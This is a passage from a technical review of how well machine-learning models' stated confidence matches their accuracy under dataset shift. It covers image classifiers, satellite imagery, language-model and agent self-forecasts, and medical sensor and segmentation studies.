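ECE was also robust on ImageNet, and EDL and the shallow ensemble became better calibrated. However, the published ECE results cover only the mildest level of corruption. The evidence for higher levels is indirect and comes from the logarithmic score for each method's estimated probability of being right, which stayed roughly constant across all levels. If a network gave every prediction a confidence of 0.785 while its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 25%, its logarithmic loss would rise from 0.52 to 1.21. A constant score therefore suggests that confidence fell along with accuracy.

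On CIFAR-10, correctness AUROC fell along with accuracy, and even the mildest corruptions clearly raised the ECE of the baseline and the shallow ensemble. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that dataset scale explains the difference from ImageNet, whose training images cover a vast range of natural images. They call this a possibility in one passage but write in another that scaling to a larger dataset resolves the problem.

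They did not test this explanation. The two experiments also differed in architecture and training, and the best CIFAR-10 methods began with an AUROC of 0.95, so their scores could fall a long way. A more direct test would involve training one architecture on different fractions of ImageNet and evaluating each trained network on the same corrupted images. They did train networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10, but only to see how the average uncertainties changed.

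The 2019 results suggest that a large training set isn't enough to keep a network calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and its ECE was at least 0.164 on a quarter of the corrupted test sets. More data may still help. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Wiles and colleagues that larger models and pretraining datasets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration under shift.

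Falling accuracy also makes selective prediction results harder to interpret. As accuracy drops from 0.785 to 0.25, the AUAC gap between random and perfect rejection grows from 0.19 to 0.35. If a method always covers two-thirds of that gap, its advantage over random rejection grows from 0.13 to 0.23, but its shortfall from perfect rejection also grows, from 0.06 to 0.12.

Two studies drew opposite conclusions from these trends. Mucsányi and colleagues took the growing advantage on ImageNet as a sign that the uncertainties become relatively better at selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats a growing shortfall on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on cancer images from a new hospital as a sign that abstention no longer isolates the easy cases. Neither trend alone shows that the ranking of predictions changed.

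### Why a constant AUROC does not make a threshold safe

Suppose a deployer chooses a threshold that accepts 90% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, the accuracy among accepted cases is

$$\frac{0.9a}{0.9a+0.3(1-a)}$$

At an overall accuracy of 78.5%, about 92% of the accepted predictions are right. When accuracy falls to 25%, only 50% of them are right. The threshold separates right from wrong predictions as well as before, but there are many more wrong ones.

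To get back to 92%, the deployer would need a stricter threshold that is about 33 times as likely to accept a correct prediction as a wrong one, instead of three times. It might accept few correct predictions. At the original threshold, coverage would fall from 77% to 45%, a useful warning sign that the deployer could notice without any labels.

The example assumes that the two acceptance rates stay the same after the shift, which a constant AUROC does not guarantee. If the shift raised every confidence score without changing the scores' order, AUROC would stay the same, but more wrong predictions would pass the threshold.

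If a model is still calibrated after a shift, a confidence threshold is safe, because predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 are at least 90% accurate, however low the overall accuracy is. Calibration under shift therefore matters even to a deployer who only wants to filter out mistakes.

### New populations, places and equipment

Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration on shifts that occur in practice. Their eight image-classification tasks included recognizing wildlife in new locations, classifying drawings after training on photographs, and reading medical scans from different equipment. For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four foundation models, which are large models already pretrained on broad data. They added a fifth foundation model for the four medical tasks. They trained a separate version of each model with each of five in-training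 calibration strategies, which gave 420 models, and combined these with ten post-hoc methods.

Without post-hoc calibration, the training strategy had a large effect on calibration error. The best strategy combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards a network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Among models trained from random weights, it gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE compared with ordinary training. After post-hoc calibration, no strategy consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, so a deployer who plans to apply it has little reason to change the training.

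The most effective correction for a single model was to fit the temperature as usual, but on held-out data that included images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for calibration under shift.

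The likely reason is that the uniform labels favour a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. Suppose a model's average confidence matches its accuracy on familiar images but is 10 points too high after a shift. Lowering confidence by 5 points everywhere would halve that gap but make the model underconfident by 5 points on familiar images. This kind of trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues chose the share of textures after comparing results on the shifted test sets, so a deployer facing an unknown shift might gain less.

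Fine-tuned foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than models trained from random weights, regardless of the post-hoc method. A separate comparison indicated that this was due to pretraining, not model size. These results are better evidence for the value of broad training data than the contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because both groups of models faced the same tasks and shifts. They still don't isolate the effect of the amount of data, since the pretraining methods also differed.

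Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their individual members. Calibrating each member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift, while calibrating the average generally gave a lower ECE on familiar data. This is probably because averaging lowers the top probability when members disagree, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes, and calibrating the average on familiar data removes that offset. Ensembles often did worse on the texture images, perhaps because they lowered confidence too far.

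*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene and found that ensembling alone did not reliably correct miscalibration on corrupted images. Its effect depended on the method of combining the members' predictions and on the metric.

### Networks that start out underconfident

Post-hoc calibration can also remove a safety margin from a single network. Hekler and colleagues found that three recent networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. They tested these and three older networks on three kinds of shifted data: ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted images; ImageNet-V2, which contains newer photographs collected in the same way as the originals; and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

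On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Shift generally made all the networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which worsened the calibration of the overconfident networks and improved that of the underconfident ones.

The same mechanism explains how post-hoc calibration can do harm. Suppose a network's average confidence is 9 points below its accuracy on familiar images, and a shift raises confidence by 12 points relative to accuracy. The uncorrected network would be 3 points overconfident. If temperature scaling had first removed the 9-point gap, and the shift had the same effect, the network would be 12 points overconfident.

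EVA's results follow this pattern. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, and the other post-hoc methods also raised it at both levels. Post-hoc methods improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, while the older ResNet and Vision Transformer improved on both. Even so, the newer networks had lower ECEs than the older ones after post-hoc calibration, including under severe shift.

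ECE alone doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so a deployer should check which it is before correcting it. Correcting underconfidence makes sense if the data will stay much the same, but it can make a network less safe if the data might change.

Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer networks are underconfident. The amount of pretraining data can't fully explain it, because the older Vision Transformer was pretrained on the same extended version of ImageNet as the three newer networks. Architecture alone doesn't explain the newer networks' robustness either, because after fine-tuning on images of skin lesions, ConvNeXt and BEiT behaved like older networks, with an ECE that rose as corruption reduced their accuracy. Hekler and colleagues think the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images.

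### Satellite images under cloud

The failure was much more serious on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 networks that turn images into features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one used random features as a baseline. The researchers kept the features fixed, trained a linear classifier on them for each of four datasets, and fitted a temperature on 400 uncorrupted images. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

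On uncorrupted images, the average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite-trained group and 0.038 for the photograph-trained group. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy across the 16 networks fell from 84% to 34%. At that level, temperature scaling slightly raised ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph-trained group.

Almost all of this error was overconfidence, so an ECE of 0.40 means that average confidence was about 40 percentage points higher than accuracy. Temperature scaling was unlikely to fix this, because the temperature was fitted on uncorrupted images, on which the classifiers were already well calibrated, and so contained no information about clouds.

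Other remedies also had drawbacks. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on uncorrupted images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Ensembles of five networks helped somewhat at the third cloud level but left large errors. For one satellite-trained network, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth.

These ensembles were much more limited than those in the 2019 benchmark because each consisted of five linear classifiers on the same fixed features. Any damage that clouds did to those features affected every member. Ovadia and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in dropout, which showed less uncertainty on shifted data when they applied it only to the last layer. The satellite results are therefore weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

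Clouds also made confidence worse at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be correct. The distance from perfect selective prediction grew from 0.038 on uncorrupted images to 0.187 at the third cloud level and 0.201 at the fifth, where average accuracy was 15%. Lower accuracy explains part of this growth, but the distance also rose as a share of what random rejection would give at the same average accuracy, from roughly 26% to 51% and then 71%. The ranking itself therefore got worse, which did not happen on corrupted ImageNet images.

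Lehmann and colleagues also report that declining the least confident 10% of cases eventually stopped improving accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because when accuracy is 15%, even declining only wrong cases would raise it to just 16.7%.

Calibration on uncorrupted images was a poor basis for choosing a network. The networks' ranking by ECE on those images had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07 with their ECE ranking at the third cloud level, compared with 0.39 for the accuracy rankings. These figures are imprecise because they come from 16 networks, but the ECE ranking became less stable as severity increased for all three kinds of corruption.

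The satellite-trained networks may have been more overconfident because their features changed less when the images deteriorated, which gave the classifiers little information about the deterioration. The evidence is a correlation across networks, and one of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was among the least overconfident.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

A model stays calibrated under a shift if its confidence falls about as much as its accuracy. When accuracy falls only slightly, confidence needs to fall only slightly too, so a stable ECE under the mildest ImageNet corruptions is consistent with an ECE of 0.40 under cloud. Severity levels are not comparable between benchmarks, so it is better to compare shifts by the loss of accuracy. At the third cloud level, the satellite networks' accuracy fell by 50 percentage points.

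The networks also differed in how well calibrated they were before the shift. A shift that adds overconfidence worsens the calibration of a well-calibrated network but can improve that of an underconfident one. Temperature scaling can therefore look harmful in a test of recent ImageNet networks and merely inadequate in a test of older ones.

Familiarity with the type of shift probably matters too. Blurring removes detail from a photograph, but a network trained on millions of varied photographs may have seen many blurred ones. A cloud, by contrast, can hide all the evidence for the correct class. ImageNet-A is unusually hard for a different reason, because it includes only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

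Corrupted-image tests also omit changes in how common each class is, which occurred in four of the eight tasks in the 420-model study. If a condition falls from 20% of cases to 5%, but images with it and images without it each look the same as before, a calibrated 0.80 probability of the condition should fall to about 0.46. A network whose only input is the image can't detect this change, and a temperature fitted on the old data won't correct for it.

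Because the right correction depends on the shift, deployers also need ways to detect a shift and adapt to it. Rabanser and Papernot suggest statistical tests that compare the features of recent and earlier inputs. They also suggest giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new data, which can work only if the held-out set contains such cases. Features can also help catch individual mistakes. Shin and Kim found that CANARY gave its largest improvements on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A.

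The most direct check is to label cases from the new setting. If a deployer labels 200 accepted cases and the true accuracy is still 92%, the measured accuracy will usually be within 4 percentage points of that. A fall to 50%, as in the threshold example, would be obvious.

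## Whether the findings extend to language models

Labelling a few hundred cases is a simple check when every image has one correct class. When a language model writes an essay or a series of computer commands, it can be unclear what the model's confidence is and whether its output counts as correct.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let $q_t$ be the probability it gives to the $t$-th token of its answer, in light of the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer with $T$ tokens is then the product

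$$q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T$$

Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, so evaluators often take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, which gives 0.9 here. Neither number is the probability that the answer is true. "Paris" and "It is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them.

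Repeated sampling avoids this problem. Semantic entropy, one of the methods reviewed in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. If seven of ten answers name Paris and three name Lyon, the entropy is 0.61, regardless of wording. The method requires several runs per question, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

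A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". A related method, P(True), asks the model whether a given answer is correct and takes the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. Stated percentages work even when a commercial service hides its token probabilities. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons in writing, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the model has written "the answer should be C", the token C is very likely to follow whether or not C is right.

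Correctness is easy to define for multiple-choice questions, mathematics with a known answer, and code with tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call defining it for free-form writing an open problem. For example, a report with nine true statements and one false one is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The individual steps of agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, are also hard to judge because several next steps may be acceptable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore compares the confidence at each step with whether the whole task succeeds.

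### ConfidenceBench

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues introduced ConfidenceBench in *Confidence Bench*, testing 15 models on 200 four-option questions. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private so that models could not have trained on them. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that no one could know without direct access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

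Each model answered the whole set three times, giving an answer and a percentage confidence for each question. The Brier score here covers only the confidence in the chosen answer, not all four options. The last column of the table gives the Brier score a model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
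|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 0.721 | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.188 |
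| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

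The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower Brier score than Gemini before rounding, and GPT-5 Standard had the lowest ECE.

Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can also do worse than this baseline. For example, one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. The comparison with a constant confidence in the last column is fairer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the random baseline but better than a constant confidence, so their percentages carried some information. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better with a constant confidence.

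Two models beat the human tester, but only by 0.002. Their scores varied more than that between runs, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. The choice of questions adds noise too. If the squared errors on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 200 questions has a standard error of 0.014. The human tester was also a single volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

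The ECE differences near the top are just as uncertain. With 200 questions in ten equally filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with confidences around 0.9 would have an ECE of about 0.05. Refusals also affected the scores, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each one as a random guess at 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions. Most refusals were on questions about the wording of texts, usually because of copyright.

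### Results for newer models

ConfidenceBench does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asking each model to name the author of a text without a list of candidates and to state its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
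| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 5% | about 43% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident, so not every model is overconfident, even on a very hard task. When it gave a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time, so a user who discarded guesses below that threshold would keep mostly correct names.

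On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the two most accurate entries scored 54.8% and 46.5%, with calibration errors of 39 and 20 percentage points. Calibration has improved since early models, which had errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%, but the most accurate entry is again not the best calibrated. These errors probably overstate how overconfident models are in everyday use, because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly.

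These scores can't be combined into one assessment of current models' calibration, because the tasks and calibration measures differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined nine recent reports by model developers, including those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none gave calibration results.

### Forecasting which conjectures a model can settle

A model that forecast its own success at research mathematics performed very differently on ranking than on calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or counterexample. In August 2026 the model assigned a probability to each, then worked on them for about three weeks with web search, computation and parallel copies of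 itself.

An audit reduced the list to 87 problems. Of those removed, eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had faulty statements. Two of those five had answers that worked only because the statement omitted a condition. The model solved nine of the 87 valid problems (10.3%) with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its average stated probability of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

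| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every problem. But the AUROC was 0.714, so solved problems tended to have higher forecasts than unsolved ones.

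Poor calibration need not hurt the ranking, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Subtracting 0.513 from every forecast, and setting slightly negative results to zero, would lower the Brier score to about 0.087 and leave the AUROC at 0.714. That is only slightly better than the 0.093 scored by a constant forecast of 10.3%. A ranking of this quality is more useful for choosing which problems to try first than for predicting whether the model will solve a particular one. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, compared with five of the other 70.

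The evidence that the model is overconfident is strong, at least for problems it chose itself, but there is only weak evidence that its forecasts can rank problems by its chance of solving them. Five of the nine solved problems belong to two groups with shared arguments. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related problems together in a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random forecasts. They also did not equalize effort across problems. If the model worked harder on problems with higher forecasts, that alone could have improved the apparent ranking.

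### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

Part of a model's overconfidence may come from the chat format. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They asked a model how likely an answer to a question was to be correct, placing the same answer either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's message.

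The main experiment tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.2. The table gives the average increase when the answer was presented as the model's own.

| Way of asking | Confidence, open models | ECE, open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.077 |
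| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| Phrase from a seven-step scale | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.222 | 0.113 |

Copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence may therefore be a simple way to improve calibration. However, the MMLU test exaggerates the benefit. It presented all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. On a version of MMLU without listed options, the open models' ECE still rose when the answer appeared as their own, but by less, between 0.063 and 0.181 depending on how the models were asked. Because copying the answer lowers confidence, it could make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

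Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, worsened calibration more than the chat format did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six models before and after this tuning and found that the average ECE, computed from token probabilities, rose from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat format raised it to 0.220. Accuracy improved at both steps, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline in calibration.

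### Agents' forecasts before they start

An agent's forecast of its own success is most useful before it starts a task, when a user can still send the task to a stronger model or a person. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models only the description of a computer task and asked for the probability of completing it. They averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts. The tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing code, came from two benchmarks, OpenThoughts-TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

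| Model | Success, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success, Terminal-Bench | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The weaker models were the most overconfident, which is a problem for a system that starts with a small model and hands a task to a stronger one only when the small model predicts it will fail. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

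Waiting until an agent is partway through a task doesn't necessarily make its confidence more reliable. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Early confidence was also a weak predictor of which tasks would fail.

### Which image-classifier findings carry over

The distinction between accuracy, calibration and ranking applies to any system that gives a confidence and can be right or wrong. In both fields, a more accurate model can be worse calibrated, and a badly calibrated one can still rank its answers usefully. The method used to extract the confidence also matters, much as the choice of aggregator does for an ensemble. On MMLU, the six instruction-tuned chat models had an average ECE of 0.29 with P(True) and 0.61 with stated percentages.

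Image classifiers often become overconfident under dataset shift because confidence falls less than accuracy. Difficulty has a similar effect on language models. Michael and colleagues asked 11 older models to predict a person's age at death and state the probability of being within a given number of years. With a margin of one year, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident on the easier version with a margin of 20 years, where average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

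Post-hoc calibration only partly extends to language models. A deployer can fit a function to stated percentages and outcomes without access to the model's internals, but the function may not suit another task. The same 11 models tended to be overconfident on logic problems and underconfident on science questions, so a correction that lowered confidence on logic problems could worsen calibration on science questions. Stated percentages can also be too coarse to rank answers. In a test from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. For 123 of these, average confidence was 98.5% and accuracy was 82.9%. Recalibration could lower the average confidence to 83%, but it could not separate wrong answers from right ones with the same stated confidence.

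Mucsányi and colleagues found that an ordinary network ranks its predictions about as well as more elaborate methods do, but this may not hold for language models. An image classifier's probabilities come directly from training on the task. A chat model's token probabilities may be distorted by instruction tuning, nearly determined by the reasoning it has already written, or unavailable. The claim of saturation is also untested for language models. ConfidenceBench compares different models, each with one way of stating confidence, so its wide range of scores isn't evidence for or against the near-ties among methods on one ResNet-50. A comparable test would apply token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence to the same current model, and score them on the same answers.

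## Evidence from medical use

Medical studies often specify who will act on a stated confidence and the consequences of a mistake, which benchmarks rarely do. They therefore show more clearly what a deployer has to test beyond a benchmark score.

### Heart rhythm and blood pressure from a wearable sensor

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures blood flow by shining light into the skin and recording how much passes through or returns with each heartbeat. Smartwatches and the finger clips that measure blood oxygen both use it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty techniques on two PPG tasks. The first was detecting atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that often goes undiagnosed, in 25-second recordings from a wrist device. The second was estimating blood pressure from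 10-second recordings.

The study used a one-dimensional version of AlexNet (an early convolutional design) and a larger residual network (ResNet). On both tasks it tested a single baseline network, MC dropout, deep ensembles of five networks, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. It added Venn-Abers calibration for AF, and quantile regression and conformal prediction for blood pressure. Quantile regression predicts chosen percentiles of the outcome. Conformal prediction adjusts the width of prediction intervals until they contain the true value at a chosen rate on held-out cases.

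The table gives some of the AF results for AlexNet. The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares the entropy of the predictions with how often they are wrong. The last two columns give the share of recordings classified correctly.

| Method | ECE | UCE | Log loss | Correct without AF | Correct with AF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single network | 0.122 | 0.060 | 1.153 | 77% | 67% |
| MC dropout | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.880 | 86% | 54% |
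| Deep ensemble | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.927 | 88% | 54% |
| MC dropout, temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.143 | 0.749 | 86% | 54% |
| MC dropout, isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.124 | 0.734 | 95% | 36% |
| Deep ensemble, isotonic regression | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.705 | 96% | 37% |
| Venn-Abers | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.739 | 91% | 45% |

The best method depended on the metric. MC dropout with isotonic regression had the lowest ECE, the uncorrected deep ensemble had the lowest UCE, and the deep ensemble with isotonic regression had the lowest log loss. The single network did worst on ECE and log loss but recognized the most AF. The best method also depended on the network, since on the ResNet the deep ensemble with isotonic regression had the lowest ECE.

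Bench and colleagues attribute the disagreement between ECE and UCE mainly to UCE comparing entropy with an error rate, which are different quantities. A prediction with a confidence of 0.80 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A calibrated network is wrong on 20% of such predictions, so the gap between entropy and error rate is large. An overconfident network with a confidence of 0.97 and the same 20% error rate would have an entropy of 0.19 bits and almost no gap. UCE can therefore get worse when a correction makes the probabilities more accurate.

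Isotonic regression reduced the share of AF recordings that MC dropout detected from 54% to 36%, a loss that ECE does not measure. Overall accuracy fell only from about 74% to 73%. The area under the ROC curve for separating AF from normal rhythm stayed at 0.82, so the network ranked the recordings about as well as before. The correction had moved the predicted probabilities for many AF recordings below 0.5, and a lower cut-off would probably recover most of them. A clinic that wants to find undiagnosed AF should choose its cut-off by weighing missed cases against false alarms.

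### How average calibration can mislead

Suppose a network states a confidence of 0.90 for every recording. It is right on 95% of 800 recordings made at rest and on 70% of 200 made during movement. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. But it is 20 points overconfident on recordings made during movement, and the ECE of 0 doesn't help a doctor who is reading one of them.

Bench and colleagues measured calibration separately for recordings with and without atrial fibrillation (AF). For AlexNet with MC dropout and isotonic regression, the expected calibration error was 0.048 overall, but 0.229 for recordings without AF and 0.338 for those with it. They concluded that recalibration favours average reliability and the more common class.

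Much of this increase would occur even in a perfectly calibrated network. For example, a network might assign a confidence of 0.80 to each of 1,000 recordings. It predicts normal rhythm for 700 and is right on 560, and it predicts AF for 300 and is right on 240. Both predictions are right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0. But it correctly classifies 90% of the 620 recordings that truly have normal rhythm and only 63% of the 380 with AF, so the ECE is 0.10 for normal rhythm and 0.17 for AF. An ECE computed separately for each true diagnosis therefore depends on how well the network detects that condition as well as on its calibration.

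In the study, the network was right on 95% of one group and 36% of the other. If its average confidence were about 0.71 in both groups, that difference in accuracy alone would produce gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.24 and 0.35, close to the reported figures. The low figure for AF is a serious weakness, but it is clearer as a detection rate than as a calibration error. To test whether a doctor can trust a stated confidence, an evaluator should group cases by something the doctor knows when reading it, such as the predicted diagnosis, the patient's age or the device.

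The small number of patients also limits such comparisons. The AF test set has 15,377 recordings but only 24 people, and five people supplied all 9,580 recordings without AF. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so these results are weak evidence of how calibration varies among healthy people.

### Blood pressure in new patients

For blood pressure, Bench and colleagues ran one test on patients who also appeared in the training data and another on new patients. The table gives the deep ensemble's results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. ENCE, a calibration error for regression, compares predicted errors with actual errors.

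| Patients | Network | Average error (mmHg) | ENCE | ENCE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seen in training | AlexNet | 10.25 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Seen in training | ResNet | 8.64 | 0.103 | 0.082 |
| New | AlexNet | 12.37 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| New | ResNet | 12.32 | 0.041 | 0.107 |

Always guessing the median pressure in the training data gives an average error of about 14.9 mmHg. The ResNet reduced this error by 42% for familiar patients but only 17% for new ones. A manufacturer that tested only on familiar patients would greatly overestimate how well the device works for a first-time user.

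Temperature scaling more than doubled the calibration error for new patients. Conformal prediction also lowered coverage that was already too low. The ResNet baseline's intervals were meant to contain the true systolic pressure 68% of the time, but did so about 65% of the time before the conformal adjustment and about 59% after it. The method's guarantee assumes that the held-out and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Bench and colleagues suspect that the held-out patients differed too much from the new ones. The held-out set had 16,200 recordings but only 45 patients, so a few unusual people could have distorted the correction. When deciding whether there is enough local data, a deployer should count patients rather than recordings.

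Even for familiar patients, the best method depended on the metric. With the ResNet, MC dropout had the best continuous ranked probability score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration. Quantile regression with temperature scaling had less than half the calibration error (ENCE) of MC dropout, but its average error was larger, at 9.38 mmHg compared with 8.38. Bench and colleagues tried only one configuration of each technique, so further tuning could change these rankings.

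### Detecting failed segmentations

Segmentation networks outline organs or tumours by labelling every pixel in a scan. A hospital that uses the outlines to measure tumours or plan radiotherapy needs to know which scans a person should check. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues tested ways to choose those scans in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024, later published in *Medical Image Analysis*), using five collections of three-dimensional scans. Four of the test sets differed from the training data, for example through new hospitals, new scanner makers or more tumours of a type that is harder to outline.

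They measured the quality of an outline with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted region $A$ and the correct region $B$ coincide and 0 when they do not overlap:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

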